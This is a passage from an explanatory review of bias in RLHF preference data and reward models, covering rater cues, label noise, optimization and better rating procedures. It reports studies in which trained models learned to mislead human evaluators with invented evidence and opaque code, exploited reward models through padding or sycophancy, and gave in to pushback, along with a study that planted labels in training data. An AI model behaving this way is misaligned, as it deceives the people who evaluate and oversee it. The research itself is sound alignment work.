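Bharadwaj and colleagues gave people and reward models the same counterfactual pairs. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and rewrote each answer twice, following Reber and colleagues' method. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena users. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art was "just lazy compared to classical techniques".

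Three people judged each pair. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required knowledge of natural language processing research. The vagueness result is less independent than the others because the researchers knew what the study was testing. All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork.

| Feature | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose it |
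|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Lists | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges in 39.4% of cases. Lists were the exception, with only about 15% disagreement, while the rate for jargon and vagueness was above 50%. The correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models.

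Counting only which version scored higher, and not by how much, can't explain the results for length and jargon. A model that had accurately learned these people's preferences would have scored the jargon version lower almost every time, but the reward models scored it higher in nearly half the pairs. Perhaps people reject jargon partly because it is tiring to read. That wouldn't affect a reward model, so it would learn to avoid jargon only if the labels penalized it often enough.

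The close match on lists mostly reflects how often people and models both chose them. If each chose the list 89.5% of the time, independently of the other, they would still disagree in only 19% of pairs. The models were therefore only a little better than chance at predicting which lists people would reject. The instructions also told the crowdworkers to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have made lists more attractive than they would be in ordinary rating work.

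### How noisy was the human majority?

The judges disagreed with each other too. On average, 71.9% of a pair's judges sided with the majority on length, 74.1% on sycophancy, 77.3% on jargon, 80.7% on lists and 85.7% on vagueness. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, because all three would agree a quarter of the time and two of the three would agree otherwise:

¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = ¾

(The figure is a little lower if some judges call ties.) On length and sycophancy, the judges agreed about individual pairs no more often than chance, so three other people could easily have reached the opposite verdict. Some of the 39.4% disagreement is noise in the human votes.

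The overall percentages are more trustworthy, because noise in individual pairs largely averages out. Excluding ties and split votes left 89 length pairs, so the 33.7% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the models' 60.1% is far outside it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to pick the better version. The models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for the crowdworkers. Developers who use such models in place of human raters could therefore introduce a preference for sycophancy that these crowdworkers didn't have.

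### Who labeled the training data?

To trace the biases to their source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined the Skywork data and described its preferred responses as "human-chosen". People chose very few of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list who labeled each part of the dataset they assembled:

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Listed annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | ArmoRM, another reward model |
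| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |

AI models therefore labeled at least 83% of the pairs. (The reward models in the comparison used a later version with about 77,000 pairs, after Liu and colleagues removed some Magpie pairs whose prompts overlapped with a benchmark.)

Even the entry for WildGuardMix is doubtful. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 labeled the responses in the training set as harmful or harmless and as refusals or not. People checked a sample of 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of them, depending on the label. Liu and colleagues then used a rule to turn the labels into preferences, without anyone comparing two responses. Under this rule, a refusal wins if the prompt is harmful and loses if the prompt is harmless.

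The remaining data, about 9% of the total, comes from HelpSteer2. Its annotators scored responses on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and the response with the higher helpfulness score became the preferred one.

The 65.5% rate at which "annotators" picked lists thus mostly reflects ArmoRM's choices. But ArmoRM may not have favored lists for their own sake. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested it on 200 pairs of responses for each of several formatting features, removing the feature from one response and leaving the rest unchanged. ArmoRM chose the response with bold text 98% of the time but the one with a list only 50.5% of the time. Lists may have been picked more often in the Skywork data because better answers contained more of them. Half of the Magpie pairs are math problems, where better solutions could easily include more numbered steps.

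In the same test, GPT-4 favored formatting more clearly, choosing the response with a list 76% of the time, the one with bold text 90% of the time and the one with emoji 87% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also compared existing records of human and GPT-4 judgments. The responses that Chatbot Arena's visitors preferred were 20% longer on average than those they rejected, while GPT-4's preferred responses on another benchmark were 36% longer. Unlike the visitors, GPT-4 also favored emoji and links. The comparison is rough because the two records cover different prompts and models, but it suggests that machine labels can reflect preferences that human raters don't share.

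Length bias is harder to explain by any of the labels. In the 2,500 training examples that Bharadwaj and colleagues checked, length had about the same correlation with being chosen as it had among their crowdworkers, who usually picked the shorter version. The labels apparently didn't train the reward models to score longer responses higher. The bias may have existed before the models were trained on these labels, because developers often build reward models from chat models that have already been through preference training. Skywork's own two reward models began as chat versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

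The comparison shows that these reward models' judgments differ from people's, but raters supplied too few of the labels for it to show that training exaggerated raters' preferences.

### Newer models penalize hedging, and sometimes length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Three came from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that combined human checks with curation by language models. One came from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth dated from 2023.

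The test of confidence compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The questions came from four sets covering common sense, math and general knowledge. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in scoring it above a plainly stated wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. The second result is the clearer error, since a wrong answer does less harm when the reader knows it is uncertain.

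People in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment also found confident wording more believable, so the models could have learned this bias from raters. But Fein and colleagues didn't show their pairs to people, so their results don't show whether raters would penalize a hedge as heavily as the models did.

The test for length bias used grade-school math problems, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171) and a padded version of the correct answer (477). The older model couldn't distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one when both were short, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, and padding a correct answer made them more likely to score it below the wrong one.

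Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to developers' efforts to remove the old preference for length. If they are right, the correction itself created this bias, which none of the four explanations covers. The penalty may also depend on the task. On a broader benchmark, one newer model's scores still rose with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model. Few people need 477 words on a grade-school math problem, but longer answers may have been better on the broader benchmark.

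Another test used questions that each model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Two Skywork models had the same size and training recipe but started from different language models, Qwen and Llama. One favored the wrong answer 24% of the time and the other 31%. Each was tested only on questions it could answer, so the two question sets weren't identical, but the gap suggests that the starting model matters as well as the labels.

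The reward models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations between score and typicality averaged about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Such preferences would be expected if the training data included AI-written responses or AI labels, but the study doesn't establish where they came from.

### Scrambled and planted labels

Deliberately changing the labels gives better evidence about training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, took 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, the dataset labeled by Anthropic's crowdworkers, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of them. Wu then trained small reward models, with 86 million or 2 billion parameters, on each version of the data.

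Random swaps add no preference for length. If the original labels favor some feature with probability P and a share s of the labels is swapped, the new labels favor it with probability:

P′ = s + (1 − 2s)P

Suppose raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the more accurate answer 80% of the time. If 30% of the labels are swapped, these figures fall to 54% and 62%. Both are now 40% as far from an even split as they were, so length should matter no more relative to accuracy than before.

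In Wu's reward models, length came to matter more:

| Labels swapped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between length and reward (Pearson) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

When half the labels are swapped, they contain no information about quality. Wu reports that the correlation had grown from 0.16 to 0.39 by that point, but the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which depends only on their order. The Pearson correlation peaked at 0.29 and then fell to 0.15. Wu attributes the fall to scores bunching near zero, though shrinking every score by the same factor would leave a Pearson correlation unchanged.

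The rise from 0.16 to 0.29, measured the same way throughout, supports the idea that training adds its own bias. When labels were unclear, these models relied more on length, which is easy to detect. Raters' mistakes are enough to cause this, even if raters have no extra preference for length.

Raters' real mistakes may do more damage than random ones, because raters probably err most often when two answers are close in quality. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs whose answers were hardest to tell apart, the smaller model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when the easiest 30% were swapped. A developer might not notice this damage early on, since swapping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy on the test data by only 0.9 points. Halving the average gap between the larger model's scores took about twice as many swaps as it did for the smaller model, so the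 effect may be weaker in the much larger reward models that developers use.

Unlike Wu, who scrambled the labels, Zhang and colleagues deliberately introduced a bias. They removed every response containing a certain format from a dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version was always labeled as preferred. Adding pairs amounting to 0.7% of the data raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%, and its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

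The planted pairs were the only ones in the data with any information about the format, and they were all labeled the same way, so the reward model learned the preference they implied. It did not exaggerate that preference in the sense of the third explanation. The experiment does show that a few labels can teach a reward model a format preference. An AI labeler that always decides close calls in favor of lists could therefore have a large effect even if close calls are rare.

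### How optimization amplifies a bias

Training a language model against a biased reward model can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior, and further rounds of training compound the effect. Developers often have the latest version of the model write new responses, score them, and train again from that version. Suppose each round multiplies the odds that the model writes a list rather than equally good prose by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A model that started out using lists half the time would use them 62% of the time after one round, 73% after two and 82% after three.

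Zhang and colleagues observed this kind of growth. They used a reward model with planted preferences for bold text and lists to train a language model in two ways. One version learned from the starting model's responses to about 60,000 prompts. The other learned in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, writing new responses for each round. The second version used about as much formatting after one round as the first did at the end of its training, and much more after all three rounds.

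They argue that bold text is easier to add than accuracy, so models learn the formatting first. Keeping formatted responses out of the reward model's data didn't prevent the problem. When the starting language model already used bold text and lists heavily, training it against this supposedly neutral reward model made it use them even more.

Similar problems appeared earlier with length. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a language model exploited a reward model based on StackExchange users' votes by writing long, lower-quality answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026), which Wu cites, argues that training can amplify sycophancy when the labels contain rater bias.

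### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether developers could catch these problems by asking people to check the finished model. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct, without knowing which were which.

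| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model based on people's judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. A change in accuracy doesn't explain these increases, because they cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Accuracy also barely improved. With the first reward, people misjudged 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

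People had three minutes for each reading question, but a typical passage would take about a quarter of an hour to read in full, so they had to rely largely on the model's argument. They were paid twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one, so they had reason to try. Those who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness isn't a good explanation.

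The trained model was better at defending wrong answers about the passages. Before training, it sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One person agreed with a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" seemed to support it. Here raters responded to the appearance of a good argument, and thinking about the argument didn't keep them from being misled.

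The programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. People who couldn't follow the code relied on tests they wrote themselves, and some faulty programs passed all of them. Shoppers in Mohsenin and Munz's study likewise relied more on a simple cue when the product information was hard to read. Training that rewards approval can therefore favor code that is hard to inspect, as well as text that is easy to believe.

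The programming reward came from two simple tests, not from raters. Wen and colleagues chose those tests because people in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way. The reward correlated at 0.59 with people's judgments, nearly as well as those judgments correlated with each other (0.63). The experiment with Chatbot Arena votes is the closest to ordinary preference training, and its increase was almost as large as the biggest one. But it doesn't show whether Arena's voters liked misleading arguments or the reward model failed to learn what they did like.

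Training the models on actual correctness instead made them more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The increase in misleading answers therefore came from flaws in the reward and isn't an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

### Predictions, raters and reward models

The final table compares the predictions from psychology with results for people and for reward models. The two sets of results come from the same pairs only for length, lists, jargon and one form of sycophancy. The results for links and exclamation marks come from Zhang and colleagues' formatting tests. A dash means none of the studies discussed so far measured the effect.

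| Cue | Prediction | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and number of points | Longer answers win unless raters find them a chore | Longer answers won more votes on leaderboards, but crowdworkers chose the lengthened version only 34% of the time | Chose the lengthened version 60% of the time, though several newer models penalized padded math answers |
| Lists and headings | Formatted answers win even where formatting is no help | Strongly favored lists in controlled pairs | Favored them about as strongly |
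| Visible effort or waiting time | A display of work helps and an unexplained wait hurts | Users of one application favored slower replies, for unclear reasons | – |
| Confidence | Confident answers win even when the evidence is weak | Confident wording made answers more believable, and crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive answers | Hedging a correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average |
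| Technical language | Familiar terms help and unfamiliar ones may hurt | Chose the jargon version 21% of the time | Chose it 47.5% of the time |
| Citations | Cited answers win even when the sources don't support them | Ordinary users seemed to reward irrelevant citations, while researchers penalized unsupportive ones | Three models chose the version with links 27%, 62% and 64.5% of the time |
| Agreement and praise | Answers that share the rater's opinion or flatter the rater win | Users rated an AI higher when it took their side, but crowdworkers showed little preference for sycophancy | Favored a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time |
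| Warmth | Warm answers win over neutral ones | Preferred advice was more validating, but a friendly tone alone didn't raise ratings of quality | Three models chose the version with exclamation marks only 28.5% to 38% of the time |
| Grammatical polish | Smooth answers seem more accurate | Penalized bad grammar more than factual errors | – |
| Repetition | Repeated claims seem truer, though repetitive answers may bore raters | – | – |

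## Which rating procedures lead people to judge the content?

Better rating procedures can reduce the biases that raters add, but not those that arise in training. According to the elaboration likelihood model, raters will pay more attention to content if they have more reason to examine it or can examine it more easily. A developer can also change the question raters are asked, or remove cues from the responses before raters see them. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from people judging trivia, headlines or products, and the few tests on people rating AI responses have often had disappointing results.

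### Accountability to an unknown reader

The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. In his team's research, expecting to explain a judgment made people more self-critical only if they knew before deciding that they would answer to an audience they respected, didn't know that audience's views, and felt no pressure to defend something they had already said or done.

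The audience's views need to be unknown because someone who knows them can save effort by adopting them instead of anticipating objections. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies, simulated a meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led participants to emphasize the information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information.

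A developer could create the same problem by grading raters on how often they agree with their colleagues. If 60% of raters choose the longer of two equally good answers, a rater who always chooses the longer one will match a randomly chosen colleague 60% of the time, while a rater who ignores length will match only 50%. A rater who finds an error that most colleagues missed would also get a lower grade.

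A better procedure would be to tell raters before each task that another rater, whose opinions they don't know, may read their reasons. This takes two people's time, and the evidence for it comes from other kinds of judgment, so it may not work for rating AI responses.

### Bonuses and personal stakes

Paying for accuracy, one possible way to make raters more careful, failed in a test on the illusory truth effect. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes two experiments in which the psychologist Nadia Brashier and her colleagues offered people a $1 bonus for accuracy. Participants might have forgotten about the money in the first experiment, so the researchers reminded them repeatedly in the second. The bonus still made no difference, even among people inclined to analytic thinking.

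A one-dollar bonus is small, but Bharadwaj and colleagues paid the same amount for a whole comparison. Double pay for correct judgments didn't protect the people in Wen and colleagues' study either. A bonus can't give raters knowledge they lack, and raters who already feel sure have no reason to check. Developers can pay for accuracy only when they know the right answer, which in practice limits the bonus to test questions hidden among the ordinary ones.

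Giving raters a personal stake in the answer is harder, and it could backfire. Chatbot Arena users have a stake because they write their own prompts, but they showed a much stronger preference than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers for answers that validated mistaken moral or interpersonal claims. A stake might therefore make raters favor long answers less but favor answers that agree with them more.

### Time and working conditions

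Extra time helps only if raters use it to examine the content. The crowdworkers in *Style Over Substance* had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. Two full-length answers together ran to about 200 words, which most people would need more than 45 seconds to read, so the delay didn't ensure that raters read both. The study had no group without the delay, so it can't show whether waiting helped.

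Much longer time limits don't guarantee success either, since Wen and colleagues' trained model misled even people who had ten minutes to test each program. To measure the effect of time, a developer would have to assign time limits at random, as in the experiment proposed earlier, which varies the cue, the content and the time limit separately. Longer limits also mean fewer comparisons for the same money.

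Poor working conditions could affect many raters in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that prolonged stress may shift what raters prefer, and that collecting more judgments wouldn't remove the shift. Suppose rested raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 50% of the time and exhausted raters choose it 60% of the time. If each group supplies half the judgments, raters will choose the longer answer 55% of the time overall, however many judgments the developer collects. The paper offers a plan for detecting such effects but no data showing that they occur.

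### Expertise and the preference for length

Raters who know the subject can judge claims that others would have to accept without checking. Zhao and colleagues report that length mattered less on SciArena, where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, than on two sites open to the general public. For each length weight, the last column below shows the chance that an answer would beat an equally strong rival if it were one standard deviation longer.

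| Site | Weight on length | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| SciArena | 0.141 | 54% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.25 | 56% |
| Search Arena | 0.33 | 58% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena has less length bias and more reliable preference data. Raters' expertise may be part of the reason, but the sites also differ in their questions and answers. Search Arena and Chatbot Arena both draw on the general public, yet their weights differ by 0.08, close to the 0.11 between Chatbot Arena and SciArena. A difference in task alone could therefore produce a gap of about this size.

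On SciArena, both models work from the same excerpts. Someone who asks about the state of a research field may also value extra detail differently from someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

The weights also depend on how much the answers on each site vary in length. Suppose that on two sites, voters' log-odds of choosing an answer rise by 1.0 for each unit of relative length. If one standard deviation is 0.25 units on the first site and 0.14 on the second, the regression weights will be 0.25 and 0.14. The second site's voters would appear less biased only because its answers were more alike in length. A controlled test would give researchers and members of the public the same pairs of answers, some padded with no new facts.

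*Style Over Substance* comes closer to this because crowdworkers and a group of 20 "experts" judged answers from the same collection under the same instructions. The experts each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Judging by the answers' ratings, experts would choose a correct answer over one with several major factual errors about 83% of the time, and crowdworkers about 59% of the time. (These figures count ties as half a win.)

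The experts weren't specialists, however, and the questions required no special knowledge, so their advantage may have come from taking more care. They also judged only 200 comparisons, so their figures are rough. Given a correct answer and one with a single minor error, such as a wrong number, they would choose the correct one only about 54% of the time.

Specialists are expensive, and their knowledge has limits. Three of SciArena's researchers reviewed 150 of its users' votes and didn't know enough about the subject to assess 17 of them.

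### Giving raters the sources

Developers can partly make up for raters' lack of expertise by giving them source material, such as the passage an answer summarizes or a reference page that settles its main claims. Raters can then compare the answer with the source instead of relying on memory. Results from the evidence panel in Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggest that reliable evidence helps.

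Giving raters access to sources may achieve little by itself. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most errors despite instructions to check facts online. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study opened few citations, though those who opened them reported less trust in the answer. A developer could make the check harder to skip by requiring raters to copy the sentence that supports or contradicts a claim. This procedure takes longer and depends on the developer choosing a reliable source that covers the claim.

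### Asking about accuracy first

The first question people answer about a statement can affect how they judge it later. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020), people rated statements for either interest or truth, then judged the truth of those statements and new ones. The second of the paper's four experiments, with 99 students, included false statements about facts the students probably knew, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard", and about facts they probably didn't, such as who the twenty-first US president was.

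The table shows how often students later judged false statements true.

| First question | Relevant fact | New statements | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| How interesting is it? | Probably known | 46% | 56% |
| How interesting is it? | Probably unknown | 55% | 67% |
| How true is it? | Probably known | 46% | 43% |
| How true is it? | Probably unknown | 51% | 56% |

Asking students about truth first stopped repetition from making false statements more believable when they probably knew the relevant fact, but not when they probably didn't. The difference between known and unknown facts wasn't statistically significant in this experiment (p = 0.133), but it was in two later experiments that tested what each participant knew, including one with a two-day delay before the final judgment.

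*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, a 2025 study, offers a possible explanation. People who judge a statement's truth may store a "true" or "false" tag with it in memory. When they encounter the statement again, they can rely on the tag instead of how familiar the statement feels.

The choice of first question may matter even when it doesn't mention truth. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* notes that headlines gained more from repetition after people had rated how funny they were than after people had rated their willingness to share them. Deciding whether to share something may already involve asking whether it is true. Ye and colleagues also found that the task at first exposure helps explain why the size of the illusory truth effect varies between studies. (Their average, after correcting for small-study effects,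 is g = 0.37, on nearly the same scale as d.)

*Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested the participants who most resemble paid raters, content moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs. In the first experiment, 199 moderators in India and the Philippines rated COVID-19 headlines for interest. They later judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines true, compared with 45.3% of new ones, so evaluating content for a living hadn't protected them from the effect of repetition. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, asking about accuracy first eliminated this effect for false headlines.

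A developer could apply this with little extra work by asking raters which claims are true before asking which response they prefer. But the experiments tested only one cue, repetition. Applying their result to length or confidence assumes that raters who start with accuracy will give those cues less weight too. Mohsenin and Munz's study of toasters gives that assumption some support, because shoppers seemed to rely less on a recommendation when asked about specifications than when asked which toaster they would buy.

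These procedures are still limited mainly by what raters know. In its account of the work by Brashier and colleagues, the British Psychological Society asks whether looking up unfamiliar claims would protect people in the same way. For raters working outside their expertise, this matters more than the order of the questions.

### Scoring each criterion separately

When raters give a single verdict, they can trade accuracy against detail or style without the developer knowing how they weighed them. *Style Over Substance* tested separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language instead. The table shows how often a correct answer of about 50 words would beat an answer of about 100 words with several minor factual errors, calculated from the two answers' ratings.

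| Judge | One overall verdict | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 41% | 40% |
| Experts | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 72% |

Asking about accuracy separately greatly improved GPT-4's judgments but did not improve the crowdworkers'. GPT-4 sometimes identified errors but still chose the longer answer, partly because the instructions for the overall verdict listed level of detail as a criterion. A separate accuracy question allowed those errors to decide the result. Raters can't penalize errors they haven't noticed, and the crowdworkers had probably missed most of them.

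Even when raters answer separate questions, length can still affect one of the scores. On helpfulness, experts would choose a 100-word correct answer over a 50-word correct one about 79% of the time. The longer answers may really have been more helpful, but a developer who averages the three scores would again be rewarding length.

To isolate fluency more thoroughly, Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting each answer into individual facts and judging them one at a time. A rater who sees a date by itself can't be swayed by a smooth introduction. Ratings of whole answers remain common even in medicine, where 9 of the 19 journal papers the team sampled used agreement scales to judge whether a model's output was correct or complete.

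They didn't test this method on raters, and it is slow. If two answers contain 30 claims each and every claim takes a minute to check, comparing them would take an hour. A developer could check a random sample of claims instead, but the sample might miss a serious error. An answer can also mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

### Checklists

Checklists save time and direct raters' attention to content by listing what a good answer should contain. But a rater can tick an item because the answer mentions it, without checking whether the answer gets it right. Longer answers have room for more items, so a checklist can favor length while appearing objective.

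Suppose a checklist has ten items. A long answer mentions nine of them and gets three wrong, while a short answer mentions seven and gets them all right. If raters give one point for each item mentioned, the long answer wins nine to seven. If they give a point for each correct item and subtract one for each error, it loses three to seven. The second method requires raters to check whether each item is correct, so the checklist loses much of its speed advantage.

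### Written reasons can hide a weak preference

Developers sometimes ask raters to explain their choices, which should discourage careless clicking and give reviewers something to examine. But the reason a rater writes afterward may not be why they made the choice. Wu had 50 people compare 20 pairs of responses each. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify selecting it.

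Participants didn't report the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next screen showed an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% probably overstates how often people failed to notice a switch. Wu counted a switch as detected only if participants explicitly wrote in their reason that the displayed response was not the one they had chosen. Someone who suspected a misclick and carried on would count as having missed it. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches, and some of their reasons drew on the response they had originally chosen. Switches were also harder to spot because the next screen didn't show the two responses together.

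Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so the pairs were often close, and many participants may have had only a weak initial preference. The experiment doesn't show that their original choices were wrong or that superficial cues caused them, but it does mean developers shouldn't treat a sensible explanation as proof that the rater judged the content.

Writing the reason before choosing might work better. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before choosing a response, rate their confidence, and repeat comparisons to check for consistency. The study didn't test any of these remedies.

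### Checking whether raters are consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to find out whether a rating reflects a stable preference.

| Check | What the developer does | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeats an item in a later session | The rater had no real preference |
| Wording | Asks about equivalent items in different words | The rater formed a preference on the spot |
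| Order | Changes the order of presentation | The rater settled for an easy answer |
| Related items | Asks several questions about the same value | The ratings don't reflect a coherent view |

They applied the first two to existing datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

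Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. These raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so removing them made the verdicts stricter, though not necessarily better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model. They acknowledge the cost of repeated ratings and suggest starting with a small share of items.

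These checks can't identify a consistent bias. A rater who always chooses the longer answer will make the same choice a month later, under different instructions, or with the answers in reverse order. SciArena's experts agreed with their own earlier votes 94% of the time after at least two weeks, and with another expert 82% of the time. A consistent preference for longer answers could also produce agreement this high.

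A developer could make the time check more useful by changing a cue before the second rating. For example, if a rater chose the longer answer, the developer could pad the other until it is the longer of the two. A rater who judged the content should choose the same answer again, while one who relied on length should switch.

### Showing both responses in one style

Removing bold text from answers stops raters from rewarding it. SciArena instructs models to write plain text and uses another model to make the formatting consistent. But it has no comparison group that sees the original formatting, so its results don't show how much this helps. A developer could measure the effect by showing half the raters the original pair of answers and the other half plain versions, then checking which group more often chooses the answer that specialists found more accurate.

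A more ambitious version would have a language model rewrite both responses to match in length and tone. This could remove several cues at once, but the rewriter might also change the content, for example by correcting an error or dropping a useful warning.

Even a perfect rewrite can hide useful differences in presentation, such as when one model explains a procedure in clear steps and the other puts it in a paragraph that is hard to follow. Users will see the original response, so the developer would need a separate judgment of presentation, based on the originals. Removing one cue could also lead raters to rely on those that remain. Something similar happened in training when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, which made a model's answers shorter but also more overconfident.

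Randomizing the order of the answers is simpler and doesn't affect their content. Elangovan and colleagues recommend it because the first answer may shape how raters judge the second. Order seemed to matter in *Style Over Substance*, where the experts favored the second answer.

### Help from AI critiques and debate

An AI critic can point out errors that a rater would miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

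In a debate, two models defend different answers and a person decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. An ordinary argument about an open question may not give judges such solid evidence.

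Both studies used models far weaker than those available in late 2026. The main worry now is that an assistant could talk a rater into the wrong verdict. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither result measures how well people judge AI responses, but both suggest that a rater's skepticism is a poor defense against a mistaken or dishonest critic.

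Debate offers some protection because each side can expose the other's errors. That protection weakens if both models make the same mistake, or if the false answer is easier to defend in a few paragraphs. A single critic has no opponent to expose its errors. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary training can make wrong answers more convincing, and a critic trained on raters' approval could likewise become more convincing when it is wrong.

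An assistant might also agree with whatever the rater says. Wu asked 13 language models to choose between two responses, then told them that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. A rater should therefore record a verdict before seeing the assistant's critique, and the assistant shouldn't see that verdict. The developer can then compare verdicts from before and after the critique, on test questions with known answers, to learn whether the critique makes raters more accurate.

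### A worked example

Suppose a user asks, "Who first reached the South Pole, and when?" Answer A says that Roald Amundsen's expedition arrived on December 14, 1911. Answer B also names Amundsen but gives the date as January 17, 1912, and adds five confident bullet points about sledges, dogs and the weather. In the procedure below, a rater compares the two answers.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
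|---|---|---|
| 1. Display | The site removes the bullets and randomizes the order | Used with people rating AI responses, but without a test of how much it helps |
| 2. Accuracy first | The rater marks each claim as true, false or unknown, before any question about preference | Extrapolated from psychology: asking about truth first worked for trivia and headlines |
| 3. Source | The rater looks up the disputed date and copies the sentence that settles it | Partly tested: reliable evidence helped people judge AI-written summaries, but the copying rule is untested |
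| 4. Reason | The rater writes a reason for a reader whose views are unknown, then chooses | Extrapolated from psychology: research on accountability |
| 5. Separate verdicts | The rater chooses the more accurate answer, then the one they would rather receive | Tested on people rating AI responses: separate criteria alone didn't help crowdworkers |
| 6. Repeat | Weeks later, the rater judges the pair again with extra padding in one answer | Repeating is tested on people rating AI responses, but changing a cue between ratings is not |

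Because A and B give different dates, the rater knows what to look up. The rater learns from the source that Robert Falcon Scott's party arrived at the South Pole on January 17, 1912, about five weeks after Amundsen's. The rater can then write that B gives Scott's date and choose A as more accurate. The rater may still prefer to receive B for its background, and the developer will not mistake that recorded preference for a judgment about the facts.

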